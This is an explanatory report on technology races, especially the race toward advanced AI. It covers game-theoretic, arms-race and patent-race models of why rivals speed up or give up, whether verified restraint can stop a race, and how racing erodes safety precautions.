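# Technology races and verified restraint: why rivals speed each other up, and whether checked agreements can stop them

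## What is a technology race, and what is verified restraint?

A technology race is a competition in which being ahead brings an advantage, so each side's best speed depends on its rivals' progress. Governments have raced to build weapons, and drug companies have raced for patents. A competitor in such a race may go faster than it would choose to without rivals, and may openly say so. Verified restraint is a proposed way to stop such a race. The competitors accept a common limit, and each can check that the others keep to it without relying on their word.

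In January 2026 the heads of two leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies described this predicament at the World Economic Forum in Davos. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too. "I think so," he said. In a separate session Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, wished for five to ten more years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at every kind of mental work. He said the obstacle was that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is hard and what it would take.

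Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as endorsing a universal pause with the words "I would prefer that". They cite a newsletter report, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, in which he uses those words to endorse a slower pace. In transcripts from the World Economic Forum and from Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, Hassabis says them in reply to a moderator who hoped that AGI would take longer. Amodei's doubt about enforcement was also narrower than it sounds out of context, because he was speaking of "geopolitical adversaries". He argued that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the remaining competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

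### Races between states and races between firms

The two races Amodei had in mind differ first in the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The firm that comes second still earns something, but less. A state in an arms race cares about its standing against the other side. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes a country's security as *m*ᵢ − ψ*m*ⱼ, or its own capability minus its opponent's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient ψ greater than zero. When its opponent gains one unit of capability, a country loses ψ units of security even if its own capability stays the same. If ψ equals 1 and both sides gain a unit, neither is any safer.

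At the extreme, the prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves the word "race" for contests with a finish line of that kind, which excludes competition over GDP. By that standard, no AGI race was under way in 2025, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and many leading models were free to download. This report uses a broader definition that requires no finish line, only a benefit from being ahead.

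Enforcement also differs between firms and states. Firms in one country share a government whose courts and regulators can hold them to a rule, but states have no authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that, because of anarchy, the steps that make one state more secure tend to make others less so, even when nobody intends an attack.

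States, however, face fewer legal obstacles than companies when they agree to limit a technology. Two governments may sign a treaty to do so. Two American companies that agree to hold back a product face Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade" (quoted in Lawfare). An agreement to delay better models resembles a cartel restricting output, and Felstead (2025) lists output restrictions among the main antitrust concerns about cooperation between AI labs, along with market allocation and information sharing. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

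Nobody knows how a court would apply antitrust law to a pause made for safety. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement, according to the American Action Forum. Just Security reports that company lawyers consider the law too unclear to let researchers approach their counterparts at other companies, even about security.

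So the law may forbid firms to make an agreement that courts could enforce, while governments are free to make one but have no court to enforce it. A government can remove the legal obstacle for firms by imposing the limit itself or by granting an exemption. Neither step binds foreign competitors, which was Amodei's difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that when employees of several AI companies called in July 2026 for tools to slow development, they asked Washington to support an international effort.

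### Two games that look alike

Game theory reduces the problem to two players, A and B, with two choices each. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only their own. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

The first table shows an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to show restraint too.

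| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. A side that abandons mutual restraint drops from 4 to 3, and a side that stops racing alone drops from 2 to 0. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each believes about the other. Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A player who is 60 percent sure its rival will restrain itself expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, although both players would prefer that neither did.

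Now raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 and leave everything else as it was.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If *p* is the probability that the other side shows restraint, the expected payoff is 2 + 3*p* from racing and 4*p* from restraint. Racing is therefore ahead by 2 − *p*, which is always at least 1. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and it gives each side 2, while mutual restraint would give each 4.

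Commentators tend to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as Transformer did after Davos and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) did too. Transformer reasoned that each executive would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone, which is true of both tables. Which table fits depends on what a competitor would do if it were certain that the other had stopped. Hassabis's answer does not settle this, since a person can sincerely advocate a universal pause and still be tempted to cheat on one.

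Researchers disagree about which table applies. For Fudenberg and Koh, it depends on the danger. If the risk of disaster is small compared with the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is large, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, in which the temptation to advance alone comes from the value of strategic control. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and control a further 4. Under mutual restraint, a country has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, keeps half the control and has costs of 0.2, for a total of 2.5. If it advances alone, its chance falls to 80 percent and its costs rise to 0.8, but it keeps all the control, for a total of 3.2. By the same formulas, advancing alone would be worth less than cooperating if control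 were worth less than twice as much as survival. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides these values, so the choice of game rests partly on a guess about what governments want.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. They begin with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because a race carries catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. With these payoffs, racing is no better than restraint against a rival who holds back, but it is still better against a rival who races. Restraint becomes the better response to restraint only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3.

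Lowering the payoff for mutual racing also makes cooperation easier in an assurance game. If that payoff in the first table is 1 instead of 2, the trust required falls from two thirds to one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about a race to superintelligence, saying that because mutual racing is so much worse than mutual restraint, verification "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible. But this assumes that the payoff for restraint alone stays the same. If a single racer can cause the disaster, the side that held back suffers it too, so its payoff also falls and the trust required may not fall at all. Gan assumes that a second racer doubles the chance of catastrophe, from 20 to 40 percent, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model only the leader's technology matters, so a rival racing close behind adds no danger of its own.

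### What checking can do in each game

In the assurance game, verification can work just by changing beliefs, without threats. If inspectors raise A's confidence in B's restraint from 60 to 70 percent, A's expected payoff is 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so A stops racing. B needs the same reassurance about A.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that its rival has stopped will still race, because racing gives it 5 and stopping gives it 4. Verification therefore works only by making a later penalty possible, and the simplest penalty is that the other side starts racing again. Suppose that B detects A's cheating in time with probability *q* and restarts, which leaves both with 2. A's expected payoff from cheating is then 5 − 3*q*, which falls to 4 when *q* reaches one third, so cheating is no longer profitable. Gan's payoffs give a similar threshold of 32 percent.

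But the threat has to be believable, so B must prefer restarting the race to standing by. In the table it does, since restarting gives it 2 and standing by gives it 0. If a renewed race were so dangerous that B would rather lose, A could cheat even with inspectors watching, because B would not restart.

Even a believable penalty does not remove the need for trust. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of catching the other in time. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 on average, and restraint alone is worth 1, because the side that held back has a 50% chance of restarting. With the other two payoffs unchanged, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and the trust required is again two thirds. Gan similarly finds that monitoring makes cooperation an equilibrium, but that mutual racing remains one as well.

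### Limits, lags and breakouts

Restraint can limit speed, capability or release. Limiting speed, called pacing, means advancing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. A pause is pacing at zero speed, and in Gan's version it stops capability research while safety research continues. A limit on capability lets each side advance as fast as it likes up to an agreed level. A limit on release lets a company build a system but not release it to customers.

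The choice matters because danger can arise at different stages. Gan separates the danger of using a powerful model from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Limiting release does little to reduce the danger of training, which is the only danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Verification means checking whether a rival is keeping to a limit, without relying on the rival's word. Some limits are easier to check than others. Anyone can see that a company has put a product on sale, but outsiders cannot see what an unreleased model can do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) emphasises that developers can copy and modify AI models and train them covertly. *The Manhattan Trap*, however, argues that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which other states could easily observe.

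Competitors guess at the progress that checks do not cover. Observed progress is what a rival has released or published, or what inspectors have measured, while guessed progress is what others suppose it has achieved out of sight. A wrong guess can start a race, since in the assurance game a player whose trust drops below two thirds will race even against a rival who intended to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that talk of an AGI race with China could become self-fulfilling in this way. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investments showed that it was running such a race.

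Even a check that works has a detection lag, the time between a rival changing its behaviour and others learning of it. This lag can delay good news as well as bad. Fudenberg and Koh study how long a firm takes to learn that its rival has stopped, whereas a treaty partner worries about how long it will take to learn that the other side has started again.

A short lag matters most when the players meet repeatedly. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that reciprocity can lead to cooperation in repeated games, and that the chances of cooperation depend partly on whether players can tell it from defection. Suppose the two sides play the game in the second table round after round, value a payoff one round away at 80 percent of a payoff today, and race permanently once they discover any cheating. A cheat gets 5 a round until discovery and 2 a round afterwards. If discovery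 takes four rounds, this is worth as much as a steady 3.77 a round, less than the 4 from honest restraint. If it takes five rounds, cheating is worth 4.02 a round, slightly more than restraint.

That calculation assumes that there will be later rounds in which to punish the cheat. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond an agreed limit, meant to win a decisive lead so that there are no later rounds. Verification therefore has to detect a breakout while a response can still change the outcome. Protecting against a reckless rival also takes more monitoring than deterring a calculating one. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is just enough to make a breakout no more attractive than cooperation, but a government that tried one anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

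## When does a rival's progress make a competitor speed up, and when does it make it give up?

Competitors choose whether to race and how fast, and they revise these choices as they learn about their rivals' progress. The main models disagree about how competitors respond. In the oldest, a model of arms races, a rival's gain always makes a country arm faster. In some models of patent races, a rival's gain makes a firm quit, and the leader then slows down.

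### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and a Quaker, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to write the causes of war as equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here *x* and *y* are the amounts of arms two countries hold, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are the rates at which those amounts grow. The term *ky* is the first country's reaction to its rival's arms. The term *ax* is fatigue, the degree to which the first country's existing arms discourage it from buying more. The constant *g* is grievance, a motive to arm that would remain even if neither side had weapons. For the second country, *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding coefficients for reaction, fatigue and grievance.

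Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at *x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and *y* = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). The two countries settle at those levels if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that fatigue outweighs their reactions to each other's arms. If *kl* is greater and grievances are positive, both arsenals grow without limit.

Two identical countries with *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 1 both settle at 2 when *k* = *l* = 0.5, and at 10 when *k* = *l* = 0.9. When *k* = *l* = 1.1, the formula gives −10, which is meaningless for arms, and the race has no limit. Starting from nothing, each arsenal follows 10(e^(0.1*t*) − 1) and eventually doubles about every seven units of time. Small grievances also have larger effects close to the threshold. If one country's grievance rises from 1 to 2, the other's arms rise by 0.67 when the reaction coefficients are 0.5, and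 by 4.7 when they are 0.9.

Adding a country can destabilise a stable race. With a reaction coefficient of 0.6 and a fatigue coefficient of 1, two countries settle at 2.5 each. If a third joins and each reacts to both of the others, each country's combined reaction of 1.2 exceeds its fatigue, and all three arm without limit.

The main objection to Richardson's equations is that they assume both sides react mechanically. Neither side considers where the race is heading, or whether the other would stop if it stopped. Richardson conceded this, writing that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". But a government that plans ahead might also follow such a rule, since Intriligator (1975) derived equations of the same type from the best strategies in a nuclear war.

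The evidence for the equations is weak. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But spending can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, as Smith points out, or because both sides are responding to a third party. One of the better fits was for India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

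### Patent races in which nobody is ahead

The countries in Richardson's model have no prize to win and no reason to quit. In a patent-race model, the first firm to make an invention wins a prize of value *V* and the others get nothing. The firms look ahead, and they risk only money. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that research in these models creates no shared risk of disaster.

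The early models measure a firm's effort, *x*, by its success rate, which is its chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. They differ mainly in when the firm pays. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) compares them, using *r* for the discount rate, *X* for the combined success rate of all firms and *c*(*x*) for the cost of effort.

In Loury's (1979) model, each firm chooses its effort once, at the start, and pays for all of it immediately. Its expected profit is *xV*/(*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*), where *x* is its effort, *X* is the total effort of all firms, *V* is the value of winning, *r* is the discount rate and *c*(*x*) is the cost of its effort. An extra rival makes each firm more likely to lose the race and waste its money, so each firm does less research, although the industry as a whole does more.

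In Lee and Wilde (1980), a firm pays as it goes and stops paying when any firm wins. Expected profit becomes (*xV* − *c*(*x*))/(*r* + *X*), and more rivals now raise each firm's effort. A firm increases its effort until the cost of a little more equals the prize minus the value of staying in the race. An extra rival lowers the value of staying in the race, so the firm gains more from winning soon and raises its effort.

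For example, suppose the prize is 1, the discount rate is 0.1 and effort *x* costs *x*²/2. When a third firm joins two others, each firm's effort falls from 0.50 to 0.46 in Loury's model but rises from 0.70 to 0.81 in Lee and Wilde's. Each firm's expected total spending falls in both models. In Lee and Wilde's, it falls from 0.17 to 0.13 because the discovery comes sooner, so each firm spends for a shorter time.

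Reinganum (1982) let each firm vary its effort over time and respond to how much every firm had learned. In equilibrium, firms ignore that knowledge and vary their effort only with the date, working harder as a fixed deadline approaches. They also work harder when they have more rivals. Part of the rise over time comes from the odd assumption that firms discount their costs but not the prize. Vickers discounted both, moved the deadline infinitely far away, and got the same constant effort as in Lee and Wilde's model.

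In some models, a firm's past research does not improve its chance of success, just as earlier rolls of a die do not make a six more likely. No firm is ever ahead, so firms ignore any progress by a rival short of the invention itself. Vickers concluded that these are not really models of races.

### Why a small lead can make a laggard quit

When past research improves a firm's chance of success, one firm can be ahead of another, and even a tiny lead may drive the rival out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms that research at the same fixed speed and become more likely to succeed as they gain experience. The prize would cover the research costs of one firm but not of both. Suppose firm A starts a day before firm B.

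If neither firm quits, A is the first to gain enough experience that continuing is profitable even against an active rival. From then on A will not quit. B is a day short of that point and would lose money by continuing, so it quits. B can foresee this at the start, so it never enters the race, even though its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as A's. The argument fails if the prize is large enough to repay both firms, because then B stays in whatever A does.

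In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two players take turns paying for progress towards a finishing line. Who wins depends on how far each has to go, how much each values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each works, so the player closer to the line may not have the lead.

Suppose that moving *d* units in one turn costs *d*², and that the prize is worth 16 to A and 9 to B. A has 3.9 units to go and B has 3.1. A could finish in one turn for 15.2 and still profit. Finishing in one turn would cost B 9.6, which is more than the prize is worth to it, and if B takes a shorter step, A finishes on the next turn. So B quits, although it is closer to the finish. A can then slow down, since two steps of 1.95 cost only 7.6 in total. Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and that competition affects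 at most its first move.

Vickers also describes a race in which one player, such as a monopolist, only wants to keep the invention from a challenger. If the monopolist is in a strong enough position, the challenger knows the monopolist would block any attempt, so it doesn't try. The monopolist then has no need to do research either, and nobody makes the invention. So a race can stop without any agreement, but only if the challenger knows exactly how strong its opponent is and how much its opponent cares about blocking it.

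### When leapfrogging keeps the race alive

A competitor that has fallen behind has a reason to continue if it can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe how it can do this, either through a lucky breakthrough or through progress that the leader notices too late.

For the first, they divide research into two stages, so that a firm with less experience may still complete the first stage before its rival. Suppose the prize is 10 and the discount rate is 0.1. Second-stage research costs 1 a year and has a success rate of 0.5. By their formulas, a firm alone in the second stage expects 6.7, and two firms there expect 3.6 each. Suppose also that first-stage research costs 1.2 a year and has a success rate of 0.3. While both firms are in the first stage, each can gain a position worth 6.7 by finishing first. A year of research then brings an expected 2.0, which is more than it costs,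 so both firms race. Once one firm completes the stage, the other can gain a position worth only 3.6. A year of research now brings it an expected 1.1, which is less than the cost of 1.2, so it quits.

For the second, they let each firm advance zero, one or two steps per period and see its rival's moves only after the period ends. Going two steps costs more than twice as much as going one. Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they tie, each has an even chance of winning.

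When each firm has one step left, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both take two steps and expect a payoff of 7 each, although each would expect 9 if both took one. If one firm takes two steps and the other takes one, the first expects 17 and the second expects −1, so each firm does better by taking two steps whatever its rival does.

When the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the follower quits with probability 0.8 and otherwise sprints, hoping to catch a leader that is going slowly. The leader sprints with probability 0.7 to guard against this. A firm two steps behind cannot catch up before the leader responds, so it quits, and the leader slows to the cheaper speed. Even a much larger prize would not bring that firm back. The sooner firms can see each other's moves, the smaller the lead needed to drive out a follower, and as the delay approaches zero, any lead is enough.

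Leapfrogging can also happen over a series of races, in which the loser of one competes again in the next. In Vickers' analysis, the result depends on how the firms compete for customers. Suppose they compete by choosing how much to produce, the most any buyer would pay is 10 above the leader's unit cost, and the laggard's unit cost is 1 above the leader's. If the next race is for a technology that lowers unit cost to 1 below the leader's, winning rather than losing raises the laggard's profit by 10.6 and the leader's by 9.8. The laggard has more to gain and is likely to overtake. If the technology instead lowers unit cost to 2 below the leader's, the leader has slightly more to gain, 17.9 compared with the laggard's 17.8. When the firms compete on price, the leader always has at least as much to gain as the laggard, and it tends to pull further ahead.

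### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

A laggard may also slow down without quitting. In another of Vickers' models, the winner is the first firm to complete three stages of research, and each stage takes a random length of time. Each firm adjusts its effort whenever either completes a stage. The table gives a firm's effort when the prize is 1.

| | Rival has 1 stage left | Rival has 2 stages left | Rival has 3 stages left |
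|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm has 1 stage left** | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| **Firm has 2 stages left** | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| **Firm has 3 stages left** | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

Both firms start with an effort of 0.299. If the rival completes a stage, the firm left behind cuts its effort to 0.190, and if the rival completes another, to 0.069. But a firm with one stage left raises its effort from 0.378 to 0.667 when a rival that had two left catches up. So a rival's success makes a firm speed up when it brings the rival level, and slow down when it puts the rival ahead or extends its lead.

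In this model, a firm's effort equals the amount that completing its next stage would add to its expected payoff. When both firms have one stage left, each expects 0.333, and the next success gives the winner 1 and the loser nothing. When one firm has one stage left and its rival has three, the leader already expects 0.830, so finishing would add only 0.170. The rival expects 0.014, and completing a stage would raise that to just 0.083, so neither firm has much to gain from hurrying. At the start, though, the two firms' expected payoffs total only 0.446, so they expect to spend more than half the prize's value trying to win it.

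The pattern is similar in a race with no finish line, where the prize goes to the first competitor to get a certain distance ahead. A contest for Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage resembles this kind of race. By Vickers' formula, a competitor one step behind works half as hard as when the two are level, and a competitor two steps behind works an eighth as hard. The leader keeps up its full effort when one step ahead and halves it when two steps ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) also found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows.

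The laboratory results in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* only partly matched this theory. Tied competitors invested more near the end, as predicted. But leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and followers did not effectively drop out as the gap widened. Rivals may give up only if they calculate ahead in a way that Richardson doubted people do.

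### Pre-emption

In all the patent races, the loser gets nothing. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied a different contest, in which two firms can both adopt a new technology and each immediately sees when the other has done so. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the first firm to adopt has the technology to itself for a while. Each firm therefore adopts earlier than it otherwise would, for fear that its rival will adopt first. This is called pre-emption.

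This simple example runs for ten years and ignores discounting. Adopting in year *t* costs (10 − *t*)²/2. A firm that has the technology alone gains 4 a year, while its rival loses 1. Once both have it, each gains 1 a year.

The second firm to adopt does best to wait until year 8, when delaying another year would save no more than it costs. A firm that was sure of being first would choose year 6. It would make 2, and its rival would lose 2. But the rival would also rather be first, so it plans to adopt slightly before year 6, and the first firm responds by choosing an even earlier date. This continues until year 2, when adoption costs 32 instead of 8. Both firms then lose 6, so being first no longer has any advantage and neither would adopt earlier. The fear of being second has moved the first adoption forward by four years.

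Pre-emption would not be inevitable if being the only firm with the technology brought just 2.5 a year. The two firms could then wait together until year 9 and make 0.5 each. A firm that adopted first before year 8 would make at most 0.125, and if it adopted first later than that, its rival would follow immediately. Mutual fear could still lead one of them to adopt in year 5, at a loss of 3 to each. The firms would therefore face an assurance game, in which waiting and adopting early are both possible equilibria. These results require each firm to see the other's move. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies pre-emption when firms cannot see how far their rivals have come.

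### After a rival announces a success

Suppose a rival announces a success that does not end the contest. The table compares how a competitor responds in each model.

| Model | Response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson's arms race | Speeds up | Always; arms level off only if *ab* > *kl* |
| Loury's, Lee and Wilde's and Reinganum's patent races | No change | Past research does not affect the chance of discovery |
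| Patent race with a head start | Gives up | The prize repays only one firm, and the laggard cannot overtake |
| Race in steps, with delayed news | Gives up | The rival is now at least two steps ahead |
| Race in steps, with delayed news | Speeds up | The rival has drawn level and few steps remain |
| Race in turns, with unequal players | Gives up | The rival can now profitably outdo any worthwhile effort |
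| Race in turns, with unequal players | No change | The competitor is still in the stronger position |
| Race in stages, decided partly by luck | Speeds up | The success has brought the rival level |
| Race in stages, decided partly by luck | Slows down but continues | The success has put the rival further ahead |
| Adoption of a new technology | Speeds up | The rival is about to adopt, and being first still pays more than being second |
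| Adoption of a new technology | Waits for its own best date | The rival has already adopted, and adoption is still getting cheaper fast |

How a competitor responds to a rival's progress depends heavily on what it would gain by coming second. Firms that fall behind in a patent race quit because the loser gets nothing. The second firm to adopt a technology still benefits from having it, so it waits for a lower price instead of giving up. Similarly, a company that can sell a second-best product has a reason to continue after a rival succeeds.

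## Does racing make competitors accept more danger?

In a race to build a dangerous technology, a competitor can move faster by taking less care, and other people may suffer if something goes wrong. Most models of these races predict that competitors will accept more danger than they would without rivals. How much more depends on who would suffer in a disaster, how close the prize is and what the competitors know about each other. The experimental evidence is much more limited.

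### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI. The AI then works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

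A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, with *e* and µ both equal to 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If team A cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.54. A does best by cutting to 0.82. B's best response is then 0.70, A's best response to that is 0.62, and so on until both reach 0.5. They stop there because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. The teams now face a 50 percent chance of disaster, and neither is more likely to win than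 when both were completely safe.

The general formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from a tiny cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams, so the loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

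The table gives the chance of disaster for several values, by what the teams know about capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With five teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI. With less enmity, a team loses less by letting a careful rival win. When µ is larger, skill matters more relative to risk-taking, so cutting safety is less likely to change who wins.

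Less intuitively, more information can increase the danger. Suppose the teams in the last row of the table happen to have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.2. The stronger team can then stay ahead only by lowering its safety level to 0.3. Across the three cases, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 25 to 70 percent.

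A large lead has the opposite effect. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the stronger team could see it was far ahead and choose complete safety. Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model, but whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on enmity and on how much skill counts. Emery-Xu's later paper, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finds public information less risky than private, except when the race is highly decisive.

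More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. If *e* is 0.5 and µ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

The model leaves out any choice about whether to compete or how much to invest. It also puts all the danger at the end of the race, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model progress itself creates danger.

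### Why more firms may mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

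When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 20 for every firm. If there is no catastrophe, AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals. The winner's expected value is then −2, while a loser's is −8, because a loser faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. Unlike a firm that has fallen behind in a patent race, it cannot protect itself by quitting.

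Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. It would account for why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. It would also account for why they might sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to keep pace.

The researchers compare several policies. Mergers leave fewer competitors, which reduces the share of resources that goes to speed. Limits on computing power always delay AGI. They make a catastrophe less likely when there are many firms, but more likely when there are few, because firms with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed. A cautious public project can offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care.

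A firm can also commit to moving more slowly. If its rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, which may leave every firm better off. So a firm may benefit from letting others verify its restraint, even if they promise nothing in return.

Whether adding competitors increases the danger depends on the model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. All the players choose the same level of activity, however much each values the prize, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. Competition creates extra danger in both models, but merging five firms into three would increase that danger in Polborn's model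 and reduce it in the other.

### Near prizes and distant ones

The time left in a race also affects how much care competitors take. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams earn a small benefit at each step of development and a large prize at the end. An unsafe team moves faster and avoids the cost of precautions, but it may suffer a disaster. Over time, teams tend to copy the strategies that earn more.

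When the prize is near, it outweighs what teams earn along the way. Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and two safe teams sharing the prize get a payoff of 1 each. Two unsafe teams would get 1.5 each if they avoided disaster, because they would finish sooner. An unsafe team racing a safe one would take the whole prize and get 3, and the safe team would get nothing.

If the unsafe strategy carries a 50 percent risk of disaster, its expected payoffs halve. Two unsafe teams then expect 0.75 each, less than two safe teams get, but an unsafe team still expects 1.5 against a safe rival, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 70 percent, the unsafe team's expected payoff against a safe rival falls to 0.9, and the game becomes an assurance game. But a team would still have to be 82 percent sure that its rival would be safe before choosing to be safe itself.

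In Han and colleagues' formulas, safety is better for both teams once the risk passes 33 percent, but unsafe behaviour still tends to spread until the risk reaches 78 percent. In their calculations, 81 percent of teams ignore safety when the risk is 75 percent, and almost none do when it is 90 percent. Starting safely and then copying a rival does not help, because an unsafe rival's early lead is enough to win the prize.

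If the prize is far away, the benefits of each step matter more than the prize. A team that copies its rival then loses only a little at the start, and reciprocity can keep most teams safe even with poor monitoring. Han and colleagues conclude that outside rewards and penalties are needed when the prize is near but may not be when it is distant. They also warn that announcing AGI is close could itself make developers less careful.

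They argue against penalising unsafe work when the risk is below 33 percent, because both teams then gain from the extra speed. But in their model, an unsafe team risks only its own payoff. If a disaster also harmed the public, a smaller risk could justify a penalty.

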